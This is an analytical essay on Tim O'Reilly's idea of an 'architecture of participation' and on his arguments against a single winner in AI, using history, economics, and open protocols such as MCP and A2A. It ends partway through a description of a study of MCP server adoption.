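# Tim O'Reilly on participation, open protocols and competition in AI

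## What O'Reilly means by an architecture of participation

Tim O'Reilly is the founder and chief executive of O'Reilly Media, which began in 1978 as a technical-writing consultancy and grew into a publisher of programming books, a conference organiser and an online learning business. He did much to spread two phrases still used in the software industry. In 1998 he hosted the meeting where a group of programmers voted to call their way of making software "open source". In 2004 he and his business partner Dale Dougherty took up "Web 2.0", first as a conference title and then as a label for websites that improve by learning from their users. He now works with the economist Ilan Strauss on the AI Disclosures Project, which campaigns for open protocols and new market rules in AI.

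O'Reilly uses the phrase "architecture of participation" for a system that lets outsiders add parts or replace existing ones without asking permission. He wants AI to have such an architecture, as the early web did, and fears that it will become one company's platform.

Three terms recur throughout his argument. Open source software comes with its source code, the text that programmers write, and a licence that lets anyone read, change and redistribute it. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging information. HTTP, for example, defines how a browser requests a web page from a server, and because the rules are public and free, anyone can write a browser or a server that follows them. An API, or application programming interface, lets outside software use a company's service. A taxi app might get its maps through a mapping company's API, but the mapping company sets the terms and can raise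 the price or cut off access.

### The 2004 essay

O'Reilly was already using the phrase "architecture of participation" in October 2001, in a passage reprinted in *Open Source Software*, an annotated archive of his essays and talks. There it applies only to programs. A well-designed project has clear protocols between its parts, so people who have never met can write parts that work together. He gave a fuller statement in *The Architecture of Participation*, published by O'Reilly Media in June 2004, where he used the term for "systems that are designed for user contribution". The users now included people who had never written code.

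His model was Unix, the operating system that Bell Labs developed from 1969. Unix has a small core, the kernel, which manages the hardware. Dozens of small programs around it each do one job and pass on their results in a standard form, usually plain text. One program finds the lines in a file that contain a certain word and another counts lines, so a user can chain the two to count the lines containing that word. Someone who dislikes the counting program can write a better one, and the other programs will still work.

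The essay relies most on a remark by Linus Torvalds, who wrote the first version of the Unix-like system Linux. Torvalds said that he could not have done for Windows what he did for Linux, even if he had the Windows source code, because "the architecture just wouldn't support it." According to O'Reilly, the layers of Windows depended on one another so tightly that no single developer could replace one of them. Access to the code is therefore of limited use to an outsider who cannot change one piece without disturbing the rest.

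The web took this beyond programmers. Early browsers had a "View Source" command that displayed the HTML behind any page, so beginners could see how someone else had made a table or a menu and copy it. O'Reilly points out that nobody thinks of HTML as open source, although its openness did much to spread the web. He makes a similar point about the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards. In its early years anyone could take part by joining a mailing list or turning up at a meeting, and companies were supposed to win arguments with their ideas, not their money.

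O'Reilly borrowed an observation about large databases from Dan Bricklin, co-creator of the spreadsheet program VisiCalc. Yahoo paid people to build its directory of websites, while the Open Directory Project, and later Wikipedia, relied on volunteers. Napster, the music-sharing service, did neither. Its software shared whatever a user had downloaded unless the user changed the setting, so people who came for free songs also enlarged the catalogue for others.

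O'Reilly thought Napster's method explained more about open source than the usual talk of volunteering did. People who use Linux or the web for their own "selfish" purposes, he wrote, "build collective value as an automatic byproduct." For example, a programmer fixes a bug because it is annoying, and the next user doesn't encounter it. An author links to a useful page, which helps strangers find it. In the 2004 essay, O'Reilly explains how people create this shared value but writes very little about who ends up owning it.

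### Four properties and some hard cases

In a later essay for O'Reilly Media, O'Reilly broke the idea into parts. His subject there was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol from the AI company Anthropic that connects AI applications to outside tools and data, and Claude Skills, which are files of plain-language instructions that tell Anthropic's Claude how to do a particular task. He named four properties:

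- **Legibility:** a person can understand what one component does without understanding the whole system.
- **Modifiability:** a person can change one piece without rewriting everything.
- **Composability:** the pieces work together through simple, well-defined interfaces.
- **Shareability:** a small contribution is useful to other people even if they adopt nothing else from its author.

None of the four is a legal condition, so an architecture of participation doesn't depend on an open source licence. Unix is O'Reilly's founding example, though it was proprietary. AT&T owned it, and Richard Stallman started the free software movement in the 1980s partly to write a replacement that users could freely copy and change. The mail program Sendmail is open source and was very successful, but by O'Reilly's own account it is monolithic and largely the work of one man. The licence of the office suite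 OpenOffice also let anyone change the code, but a newcomer who wanted to alter one feature faced a very large, tangled program.

O'Reilly allows that a monolithic project can succeed, so Sendmail does not refute him. He claims only that the projects with large communities of developers got them by being modular, and he cites the programming language Perl, whose use took off along with a public archive of add-on modules. This is plausible, but his evidence is a handful of well-known successes, and he does not count the modular projects that nobody joined.

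Napster is a harder case. Its users built the catalogue, but they could not read, alter or replace any part of the file-sharing program. The company also kept the index of who had which song on its own servers, and when American courts ruled against it in 2001, the service shut down. Napster therefore fits the 2004 definition but, apart from the song files, has none of the four properties. Much the same is true of Amazon's customer reviews.

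The two definitions are about different people. Under the 2004 definition, a participant is anyone whose behaviour adds something, knowingly or not. The four properties describe what people need if they want to make something of their own.

### Contributing, controlling and getting paid

O'Reilly's view of Amazon has changed a good deal. In a talk in 2000 he grouped its customer reviews with open source projects. In 2004 he praised the company for adding an architecture of participation, "by consistent effort", to a business that would not naturally have one, with the help of its Associates programme, which pays other websites for sending it customers.

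By June 2026, O'Reilly was using Amazon as a warning. *The Architecture of Participation* (O'Reilly, 2026), an essay on countries' efforts to control their own AI, compares weaker trading nations to the small businesses that sell on Amazon. These businesses are "free to participate, on terms they don't control", and Amazon ends up with a large share of the value of their work. The essay also gives a stricter definition of an architecture of participation. O'Reilly now writes that the most important features of the web and open source were that they had no central gatekeepers and that value circulated among the participants instead of flowing to the centre.

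In 2004 he had reviewers and referring websites in mind, and in 2026 he means sellers, so he is not flatly contradicting himself. But the reviewers also fail the new test, because Amazon decides how to rank and display their reviews and pays them nothing.

Contributing to a system, controlling it and earning money from it are separate things, and O'Reilly's examples combine them in different ways:

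| Participant | Contributes | Controls | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a Unix tool | A program that others can combine with theirs | The tool, but not AT&T's kernel | Nothing from the system itself |
| Author of a web page | A page that others can link to and learn from | The page and the choice of host | Nothing from the web itself |
| Napster user | Songs, by default | Only the files on their own computer | Other people's songs |
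| Amazon reviewer | A review | Little beyond the decision to post | Nothing |
| Amazon Associate | Customers | Their own website, but not the commission rate | A commission |
| Amazon seller | Goods | Their stock, but not the marketplace's rules | Sales income, less Amazon's fees |

The early web gave its authors far more control than Amazon gives its sellers, but it paid them less. So an open system doesn't guarantee participants an income, and they may have no say in a system that does pay them.

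Control has always been part of O'Reilly's idea. It appears in his account of the IETF and in a 2003 blog post, where he defended the right to fork (to copy a project's code and develop it separately) as a way to restore competition to an industry dominated by a few large firms. Payment is a newer element. In *Human-Pilled*, O'Reilly (2026) complains that the AI labs' chief economists study job losses but not the mechanisms that might create new economic opportunities for people. In *What Happened to Silicon Valley?*, O'Reilly (2026) lists "a circulatory economy of value" alongside openness, portability and interoperability as the direction the industry should take. He acknowledges a business interest here, since his company earns its money by passing on expert knowledge, which AI systems can now supply too.

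### Morozov's objection

The writer Evgeny Morozov had stressed the difference between contributing and controlling in "The Meme Hustler", a long attack on O'Reilly published in *The Baffler* in 2013. Much of the essay is personal, but its underlying argument is serious. A defender of O'Reilly remarked on the intensity of Morozov's disdain in Wetmachine's *The “Meme Hustler” hustler*.

Morozov argues that the people in O'Reilly's favourite examples, such as customers who rate their purchases on Amazon or Gmail users who report spam, improve the service only by giving feedback to whoever runs it. They have no part in designing the system and no say in its future. Some of them don't even know they are participating, like the blogger whose links improve Google's search results. In politics, participation means having some influence over the people in power. Morozov writes that in O'Reilly's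 examples "no power changes hands", and that using one word for both hides this difference.

He also argues that if openness depends on what suits the market, a change in the market can end it. The essay, which ZNetwork reprinted, contrasts O'Reilly's open source with Stallman's free software, whose licences gave users rights to run, study, redistribute and improve a program. Nothing comparable protected "View Source", which browser makers included out of habit, and the openness that people had taken for granted was lost as apps began to displace the browser. The free-software advocate Bradley Kuhn urged readers to finish the essay and, in *The Punditocracy of Unelected Technocrats* (2013), counted O'Reilly among the "spin doctors" who pose as friends of software freedom.

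Against Amazon, Google and Napster the objection seems to me unanswerable.

It is much weaker against Linux or the IETF, where a contributor could replace a part, leave with a copy of the whole, or join the debate over the standard. O'Reilly opened the 2004 essay with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor's maxim that "architecture is politics", but he then celebrated several companies whose architecture kept control in their own hands.

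The 2026 definition is hard to reconcile with a position O'Reilly took in July 2001. In a dispute with Stallman, he argued that the most basic freedom in software is the creator's freedom to offer work on any terms, which the recipient may accept or refuse. Amazon's sellers are likewise free to refuse its terms. O'Reilly now objects to the sellers' situation, but to do so he has to add that a right to refuse means little when there is nowhere else to sell. That is close to what Stallman's side had already been saying about users.

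O'Reilly had told an earlier critic of his vocabulary that a metaphor helps people see what they might otherwise miss. Morozov quotes this and replies that a metaphor also stops people seeing things. O'Reilly concedes more to his critics in later work. In 2018 he warned a conference audience that the platform companies built on open source had lost their way. In *Reclaiming our Freedom in the AI Era*, a speech for an Irish programming conference on 20 November, O'Reilly (2026) honours the independent developers whose work let others "study a program, change it, and pass it on", which is nearly Stallman's list.

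His heroes in that speech are still independent developers, though, and criticism on this point has continued since Morozov's essay. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, argues that open source set out to free computer users but freed developers instead. Kelkar thinks the campaign for open-weight AI (models whose learned parameters anyone can download and run) now has to decide whom it wants to free.

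O'Reilly returned to Unix in a keynote at George Mason University on 2 December 2026. *Tim O'Reilly keynote* (Tamari, 2026), written from an attendee's notes with help from Claude, reproduces his slide of the kernel and its surrounding tools, captioned "anyone can add a part, anyone can replace a part, the architecture remains". Sellers on Amazon can add to it, but they cannot replace its search ranking with a better one. The caption doesn't mention payment, but O'Reilly touched on a related issue elsewhere in the talk, when he described how Google and Amazon had found new ways to match people with what they wanted and then abandoned those methods to raise their own profits. Unix programmers shared small tools and web authors shared pages, but O'Reilly said nobody yet knows what the "unit of sharing" is in AI.

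## His argument against a single winner in AI

O'Reilly expects that the companies now leading in AI will not control it in the end, and he thinks investors do harm by betting that one of them will. He bases his argument on the history of computing, venture capital's effect on ride-hailing, the falling price of AI models, and how successful platforms have come to treat the businesses that depend on them.

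### Three eras of computing

In an article for O'Reilly Media (2025), O'Reilly divides the history of computing into three eras. Each began with many scattered innovators, went through fierce competition and ended with gatekeepers: IBM in mainframes, Microsoft in personal computers, and Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple on the internet and mobile phones. AI is the fourth era, and he thinks it has barely started.

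O'Reilly argues that people misjudge the start of an era because they look for a replacement for the last monopolist. IBM's power came from hardware, so companies raced to become the dominant maker of personal computers, but Microsoft won with software. Netscape, which made an early web browser, then tried to become the Microsoft of the internet. The online service AOL saw that content and community would matter more than software, but it too acted as if the market were ready for a single owner. O'Reilly thinks OpenAI is more likely to be the next Netscape or AOL than the next Google.

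His July 2026 essay *Differentiation and personality in AI models* gives a newer example of the same blindness. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and by 2021 the company had a capable chatbot called LaMDA. Google didn't release it, because a program that gave direct answers to questions threatened a search business worth more than $160 billion a year. OpenAI had no such business to protect and released ChatGPT in 2022.

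The obvious objection is that all three of his eras ended in concentration. His history gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI will be the gatekeeper, but no reason to doubt that there will be one. Netscape is also an awkward precedent for his argument, because it lost to the previous era's gatekeeper, Microsoft, which gave away a rival browser with Windows. Google hesitated over LaMDA but is now one of the three leading developers.

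O'Reilly might reply that the open years are worth prolonging because participatory markets are the innovative ones. But AI's open years may already be over. Kelkar quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht, who complains that machine learning research turned sharply towards "consolidated, closed development" when large language models arrived.

### The Uber comparison

O'Reilly (2024), in *AI Has an Uber Problem*, starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among all its members. A market can use that knowledge, because people try different things and customers choose among them. O'Reilly applies this argument to Silicon Valley, where he writes that startups compete for the backing of a few rich investors before they compete for customers. The chosen company can then sell below cost and sign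 up users faster than anyone else, a strategy that the investor Reid Hoffman named "blitzscaling" and recommended.

Ride-hailing is O'Reilly's main example. A startup called Sidecar pioneered the use of GPS to match drivers with passengers, but it could not raise enough money and soon fell behind. Uber and Lyft spent billions of dollars on subsidised rides, and Uber kept attracting capital by promising that self-driving cars would later cut its costs. Once their competitors had gone, the two companies had a duopoly and raised prices steeply, charging as much as the old taxis and often more. O'Reilly complains that nobody found out whether other prices, or other ways of paying drivers, would have worked better.

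Google raised only $36 million in venture capital on its way to dominance. According to the blog post *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, OpenAI closed a single round of $110 billion in February 2026, about three thousand times as much. Amazon committed $50 billion of that and SoftBank $30 billion, together nearly three quarters of the round.

O'Reilly concedes that training large models is expensive, which is the main weakness of the comparison. Uber and Lyft used satellites and smartphones that others had already paid for, so they could spend their investors' money on discounts. He approves of Tesla and SpaceX, which spent theirs on factories and rockets, and training a model is more like building a rocket than discounting taxi rides. He answers that investors who put in billions expect to get back a hundred times as much, and that the AI companies may be able to deliver this only by crushing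 all competition.

O'Reilly's worry about motives is reasonable, but it does not show that the strategy will work. Capital left American ride-hailing with two companies, but in AI it has so far funded several strong rivals at once. Google's history also weakens his argument, because the company raised very little and still became a gatekeeper.

His complaint about developers is more convincing. OpenAI charges them for access to its models and has also moved quickly into image generation, video, speech and programming. O'Reilly would have liked dozens or hundreds of companies to explore each of those areas.

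### Whether AI pays its way

A startup has "product-market fit" when it has found something that enough people want. In O'Reilly Media's 2025 article, O'Reilly also requires a business model that covers the cost of the service and creates value for more than the central platform, and he did not think AI had one.

OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026, which shows that it still relies on investors but doesn't show whether its sales cover its costs. What the round means for O'Reilly's argument depends on what the money pays for. If OpenAI loses money on each answer it sells, more customers will deepen the loss, as with Uber's subsidised rides. If its current services make a profit and the investors are paying for the next model, OpenAI looks more like Tesla in its early years.

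In his PyCon Ireland speech of 20 November 2026, O'Reilly made a longer-term version of the argument. He said that every major technology arrives in two stages, first the invention and then the business models that make the most of it. The earliest business models usually imitate older ones. The web dates from 1991, but web advertising did not take off until Google had worked out how to rank pages and auction advertisements. Creators could make a living on YouTube only after it built Content ID in response to the music industry's lawsuits and takedown notices. O'Reilly calls systems like these "mechanisms" and told the programmers that AI still lacks its own.

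This makes the lack of a working business model less damning, since he would expect it early in the life of any new technology. OpenAI or Anthropic might also find the missing mechanism, as Google did for the web. The speech even includes Uber and Lyft among the successes, as companies that turned Sidecar's idea into "the on-demand economy". That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 essay, in which they had cut short the search for a good business model.

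### Whether models are becoming commodities

In an interview with Big Think, O'Reilly says that some American labs have promoted the idea of a winner-takes-all race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a human can. Meanwhile, Chinese companies have built models close to the best for much less money. He argues that the American labs may never recover what they have spent if they end up selling a commodity, a product that people buy on price because one supplier's version is as good as another's.

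*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software, compares open and closed models. On 1 September, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score of ability, were closed, and the next four had open weights. The best open model scored three points below the leader and cost 60% as much. Mozilla also compared the length of task that models can handle, measured by how long the work would take a person, and found open models about 4.4 months behind. It concluded that either kind is adequate for tasks of under eight hours.

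New closed models have come out since, and in December 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind. The Wall Street Journal's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella*, a June interview, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the three companies building the most advanced proprietary models. The leading labs also have stronger unreleased models, so the actual gap is wider than the gap between released models.

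O'Reilly found it easy to switch between leading models. In *Differentiation and personality in AI models*, he describes using up his allowance of Anthropic's Fable halfway through a project. He gave OpenAI's Sol a zip file with the training data and a summary of progress, and it carried on from there. Both are closed, top-rank American models, so his experience is evidence of competition among the leaders, but little evidence of whether a cheap open model would have done as well.

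Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, predicted in May 2026 that open models would mostly serve automated business tasks and low-cost uses, while closed agents would do the more valuable knowledge work and bring in the revenue to train their successors. If so, models are becoming a commodity for routine work, and three companies are competing for the more valuable work.

Ordinary economics gives a reason to expect even fewer. Training a model is a large fixed cost, and serving one more customer costs little by comparison. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion on training, and one has 100 million customers while the other has 10 million. To recover that cost, the larger needs $100 from each customer and the smaller needs $1,000. The larger can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model, and either will bring it more customers. Economists call a market a natural monopoly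 when one supplier can serve all of it more cheaply than several could.

Two things have worked against a single winner in AI. A model goes out of date within months, so the leader must keep paying the fixed cost of training a new one to stay ahead. Followers can avoid part of that cost by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models.

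The best argument for a lasting winner is that AI may speed up AI research itself, which could make a lead of four months permanent. A lab with the strongest model could keep it private and use it to design the next one, which would be even better at research. Its rivals would have weaker models to work with, so they would fall further behind with each round, and they could not catch up through distillation without access to the leading model.

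If this were already happening, closed models should be improving faster than open ones. But according to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This projection is crude, and it is based on published models, whereas a runaway lead would show up first in private ones.

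O'Reilly hardly engages with this possibility. He told Big Think that AI is "normal technology", subject to physical limits and slow to change the world, and that talk of imminent AGI is nonsense. His case against a single winner depends heavily on that judgement. Yet in *Human-Pilled* he accepts the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that methods which scale with computing power beat methods built on human expertise. "Brute force wins out in the end," O'Reilly writes. This is hard to reconcile with his hope, in the Uber essay, that specialist companies could prosper by adapting small open models to their own fields. The bitter lesson favours whoever can afford the most computing power, although that could still be several companies.

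Cheap models would not eliminate gatekeepers either. O'Reilly's research group argued in *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (2025) that as models converge, the advantage passes to whoever holds the users' data.

### The Gates test and the two kinds of rent

According to a well-known story, Bill Gates told Chamath Palihapitiya, who was running Facebook's programme for outside developers, that Facebook did not have a platform. Gates said that a real platform creates more value for everyone else than the company that owns it is worth. O'Reilly repeats the story in the O'Reilly Media article and adds that benefits to consumers are not enough, and that developers and entrepreneurs must also be able to profit from their inventions before the platform's owner takes that profit for itself.

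It is nearly impossible to measure whether a company passes this test. Investors valued OpenAI at $840 billion in February 2026, but nobody has a comparable figure for everything that other people have built with its models. A company can also pass the test and still be a monopoly. Gates's own company, Microsoft, supported a huge industry of Windows software while it dominated personal computing. O'Reilly said in Software Engineering Daily's *Tim O'Reilly on the Future* (2018) that Microsoft then squeezed the life out of that market.

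O'Reilly uses the idea of economic rent to explain how a company goes from one condition to the other. Economic rent is income that a firm earns from its position, beyond what it needs to keep supplying the product. In *Rising tide rents and robber baron rents*, O'Reilly (2024) argues that the leaders of a new technology at first earn "rising tide" rents, which are unusual profits from solving new problems, and that their suppliers and even their competitors benefit too. Later, when growth slows and a company can no longer raise its profits by finding new users, it earns "robber baron" rents by taking more from its existing users and suppliers, who by now have few alternatives.

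His usual example is Amazon. Its search algorithm favours products with low prices and good ratings, but in a passage quoted in Conffab's *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* (2024), he complains that the company now puts advertisements above those results. Sellers pay for positions that good products once got for free, and shoppers have to scroll further to find those products.

O'Reilly returned to the subject in "What Happened to Silicon Valley?", which he gave at Johns Hopkins University as the annual Margaret Levi lecture in political economy and published in November 2026. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, in *科技教父蒂姆·奧雷利示警 矽谷正從價值創造轉向價值萃取* (2026), reported that, by his figures, only about 6% of Google's early search results carried advertising, while a typical Amazon results page now has 16 advertisements and four ordinary results. The two figures come from different companies and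 don't measure quite the same thing, so they only illustrate the shift from creating value to extracting it.

The lecture mainly adds a point about the stock market. A share price reflects the profits investors expect for decades ahead, so a company that has sold shares on a promise of growth must keep growing or its share price will fall. 商傳媒's *曾引領創新的矽谷為何走樣？* (2026) gives his examples from early 2021, when investors were paying about $600 for each dollar of Tesla's annual profit, $67 for Amazon's and $34 for Google's. He also said 75% to 80% of companies now going public have yet to make a profit.

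The pressure is real, but in these examples it doesn't correspond to the extraction. Google, one of his main examples of a company that turned against its users, had the lowest figure of the three. Tesla had by far the highest, yet in 2024 he praised it as a model of how to spend investors' money. Slowing growth, combined with customers who can't easily leave, explains the extraction at Google and Amazon better than their share prices do.

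O'Reilly also became more critical of blitzscaling, which he now calls morally bankrupt because it defines winning as capturing value instead of creating it. He compared AI companies' unlicensed use of copyrighted work to the enclosures, in which landowners fenced off common land. The parallel is loose, because copying a book doesn't stop others from using it. Amazon's sellers are a closer parallel, because authors can also lose income to a company that stands between their work and its audience.

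### Nadella's version

In the spring of 2025 O'Reilly emailed Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to complain about Silicon Valley's "monolithic winner-takes-all architecture" for AI. He asked for an architecture in which AI systems from different makers could cooperate and existing companies would not become colonies of the AI labs. Microsoft was already working on such a project, NLWeb, which gives websites a conversational interface that AI agents can also use. Nadella invited O'Reilly's company to join the launch, so O'Reilly was a partner in the project when he praised it.

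A year later Nadella (2026) made much the same case in public, in *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*. He warns of a world in which every industry gives up value to "a few models that eat everything they see", and compares this to the way outsourcing hollowed out towns and industries. He argues that each company should build its own learning system on top of the models, with private tests and training data drawn from its own work. To check that it is in control, a company should ask whether it could replace the underlying model without losing the expertise it has built up. *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, a post on John Battelle's blog, notes that Nadella also invoked the Gates test. The post welcomes the essay but expresses the wish that Nadella had claimed the same control for individuals as for firms.

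Microsoft has a lot to gain from this advice. In a follow-up in July, Nadella urged companies to keep their data in private cloud environments and to use software that lets them switch between AI providers. Fortune (2026) noted that Microsoft sells both. The company has no leading model of its own, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was releasing cheap models and considering hosting DeepSeek's. Cheaper models leave its customers more to spend on Microsoft's cloud and office software.

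Nadella is well placed to judge and may still be right, but he has grown less confident on the point O'Reilly's argument most depends on. In March 2025 he said that models were "getting commoditized". By June 2026 he was warning that companies' knowledge might become the commodity instead. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* interprets this shift as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic have proved harder to match than he had hoped. It adds that Microsoft is trying to keep business customers tied to its Azure cloud and its tools, partly by bundling AI with Office. A company that took Nadella's advice might be able to change models whenever it liked and still find it very hard to leave Microsoft.

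## How open protocols would let many AI systems work together

Nadella advises companies to make sure they can replace their AI model. O'Reilly wants people to be able to replace every part of an AI system, and he expects open protocols to make that possible. His main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, began work on it in July 2024, and the company released it that November.

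### How MCP works

An MCP server is a program that gives AI applications access to a service, such as a calendar, a company database or the code-hosting site GitHub. An MCP client is the part of an AI application that connects to servers.

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to find their notes about otters. The client requests a list of tools from the server for their note-taking service. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the information the tool needs. The model reads the list, chooses the search tool and supplies the word "otters". The client sends this to the server, which runs the search, usually through the service's API, and returns the results. The model then uses them to write its answer.

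In the July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026), each request also carries the protocol version, the application's name and a list of its supported features. Older versions opened a session with an exchange of messages, so a service running on many machines had to keep track of its sessions. Now any of those machines can answer any request. If a tool needs more input from the user, such as permission to delete data, the server returns a request for it, and the client resends the original request with the answer attached.

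Without a shared protocol, developers must write a separate link for each pairing of application and service, so ten applications and 50 services would need 10 × 50 = 500 links. With MCP, each application needs one client and each service needs one server, for a total of 10 + 50 = 60 implementations. Adding an eleventh application would take 50 more links without MCP, but only one more client with it. This helps small companies most, because they might not be able to write 50 links.

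O'Reilly, Strauss and their colleague Isobel Moure make this argument in *Protocols and Power* (2025), a version of *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* published in their project's newsletter, Asimov's Addendum. They add that MCP makes models easier to swap, because a user who moves to another AI application can connect it to the same servers. They also admit that developers still had to handle logins separately for each pairing of application and service, because services had different ways of checking who users were and what they were allowed to do.

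Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in April 2025, connects agents to one another. An agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities and how to contact it, and other agents can read the card and send work to that agent. A travel-planning agent could find a hotel's booking agent this way, even if different companies had built them. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol. But backing a protocol takes little effort, and Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reported in November that only five of 22 AI firms used it.

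Microsoft's NLWeb adds an MCP server to a website, so agents can use the site's content. O'Reilly Media says it built its demonstration for the NLWeb launch in a few days.

### Why protocols might shape a market

O'Reilly became interested in protocols through his work on regulation. When he and Strauss started the AI Disclosures Project in 2024, they wanted AI companies to report the internal measurements they use to run their products, but governments soon lost interest in such rules. In *Missing Mechanisms for the Agentic Economy*, from Asimov's Addendum, O'Reilly explains how this setback led him to see protocols as disclosures that serve a practical function. For example, a web browser identifies its type to the server with every request, and the server can send a different page in response, so nobody has to file a report. He describes accounting standards and road signs in the same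 way, and suggests that regulators monitor AI at the points where systems exchange information, much as banks monitor payment networks for fraud.

But a protocol discloses only what the two sides need to complete their exchange. An MCP request identifies the application and the tool, but it doesn't include the assistant's reason for choosing that tool over a competitor's, which is the kind of information O'Reilly wanted about Amazon's search results. Dash (2025), in *MCP is the coming of Web 2.0 2.0*, welcomed MCP as a return to the open web but complained that it doesn't let users know what a platform does with their data.

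O'Reilly also likens the metered API through which OpenAI sells access to its models to a railroad, where all the traffic passes through a central hub. Open models connected by shared protocols would be more like a road system, which anyone can use by following the rules. But somebody has to maintain roads and enforce their rules, and the comparison leaves open who would do this for AI.

O'Reilly borrows a distinction from Venkatesh Rao, a writer who studies protocols. Rao calls an API an "engineered agreement", enforced by one dominant party, and a protocol an "engineered argument". Outsiders can only accept an API's terms or leave, but people who disagree about a protocol can each build their own version, and the one that enough others adopt wins. O'Reilly's example is the early IETF, where people had to support their proposals with software that worked with other people's.

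Rao means "argument" literally. When two computers on an early Ethernet network transmitted at the same time, each detected the collision and waited a random time before trying again, so no central controller had to decide which went first. Rao also warns that established protocols are nearly impossible to replace. The main email protocol, for example, dates from 1982.

O'Reilly says the chatbot market looked like a race to become the next Windows until MCP arrived, and then it looked more like the web, with room for many winners. That is a stronger claim than he and his co-authors make in *Protocols and Power*, which points out that Google leads in browsers and email even though the web and email both run on open protocols. An open protocol lets competitors enter a market, but one company can still come to lead it.

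The Harvard Library Innovation Lab's guide *Agent Protocols Tech Tree* provides some independent support for O'Reilly's emphasis on protocols. It describes an agent as a model that uses tools in a loop. Since many models are available and the loop is simple, no company or government can easily control how people build agents. Protocols may have more influence, because they make some kinds of agent easier to build than others.

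### The Apache story

O'Reilly's example is Apache, an open source web server (the program that sends pages to browsers). In 1995 Netscape and Microsoft each made both browsers and servers, and the press wondered which would control the web. O'Reilly compares today's OpenAI and Anthropic to those two companies. By his account in a 2026 essay, Netscape and Microsoft raced to add every feature they could think of, while Apache remained a simple web server with an extension layer, so outsiders could add what they needed without asking permission or waiting for the next release. Within a few years it was by far the most popular server. Developers combined it with Linux, the MySQL database and languages such as Perl and PHP, and could later replace one of these and keep the rest.

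Apache's modular design doesn't fully explain its success. Developers could also extend Netscape's and Microsoft's servers, through interfaces named NSAPI and ISAPI, and Apache had the further advantages of being free and open source. O'Reilly Media's earlier essay on MCP and skills lists Kafka and Spark among the frameworks that developers added to Apache, but these are separate data-processing systems that share only the Apache name and foundation. The modules that let the server run PHP or encrypt its connections would have been better examples.

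O'Reilly credits open source with letting Google and Amazon grow outside Microsoft's control, and both are now among his main examples of gatekeepers. Apache helped stop Netscape and Microsoft from controlling web servers, but other companies took control of search and shopping, which run on top of those servers. If MCP succeeds in the same way, the AI labs might lose control of the connections between models and tools while someone else becomes the gatekeeper for the applications.

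### Open weights, GPTs and skills

Public debate about open AI is mostly about open weights. O'Reilly calls these "necessary but not sufficient" and compares them to chip designs. If Intel had published its designs in the PC era, some people would have found them useful, but the designs would not have produced Linux or Apache. Very few people can retrain a large model, but anyone who can write clear instructions can write a skill. He therefore expects most participation to happen at what he calls the interface layer, where MCP and skills connect a model to particular uses.

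By 2026 O'Reilly seems less sure that open weights are necessary. He calls them "table stakes", but he also writes that opening access to context, the data an application draws on, would open the market whether or not the model's weights were open. The second position suits Anthropic, which publishes protocols but keeps Claude's weights closed. Members of its MCP and skills team commented on a draft of the earlier essay, corrected technical details and confirmed that he had understood their intentions. One of them had made much the same comparison in a talk, likening models to processors and skills to applications. O'Reilly disclosed all this and said the opinions were his own.

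That essay contrasts skills with OpenAI's custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files. Other people could use a GPT, but they could not easily see how it worked or copy part of it. O'Reilly's best example is ChatGPT's study mode, which teaches by asking questions, checking the answers and adjusting the difficulty. OpenAI built this feature itself and kept it inside ChatGPT. If the company had published it as a skill, a medical lecturer could have read the instructions, rewritten them for anatomy students, connected them to the course materials through an MCP server and shared the result.

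This contrast is now out of date, and events have mostly gone in O'Reilly's favour. Anthropic made the skill format an open standard in December 2025, and more than 70 platforms have since adopted it, including ChatGPT, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills* gives the date as 11 December 2026 and says Google will start to retire Gems, its equivalent, in March 2027. OpenAI is replacing GPTs with plugins, which combine reusable instructions with connected apps. However, OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that people who can use a public GPT may not get access to the plugin that replaces it.

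Anthropic counts 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. These figures show wide use, but they don't measure how often people adapt someone else's skill, which is the kind of participation O'Reilly cares about most.

More recently, O'Reilly has worried that this editable layer may matter less with each generation of models. The developer Drew Breunig told him that the labs keep moving product behaviour into the weights, where outsiders can't see or change it. O'Reilly writes that such a model becomes "an appliance you rent". Labs have good reason to do this, because a customer who types a vague request still expects a decent result. Breunig thinks the labs are giving up diversity for reliability. He has started to use the Chinese open models GLM and Kimi because they follow directions better inside his own harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions).

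If Breunig is right, open weights matter more than O'Reilly's chip comparison implies, because no skill or protocol can reveal what a lab has trained into a model. The evidence so far is one developer's experience. Addy Osmani, who co-chairs O'Reilly's AI conference, told him that the people he works with constantly rewrite the harness and skills, but almost none of them alter weights.

### Testing the decentralising claim

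O'Reilly's group argued that MCP could help to decentralise the AI market, and then collected some evidence. In *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025), O'Reilly and his three co-authors took 2,874 MCP servers from the directory PulseMCP and looked up how many stars each had on GitHub. Developers use stars to bookmark a project or show approval of it.

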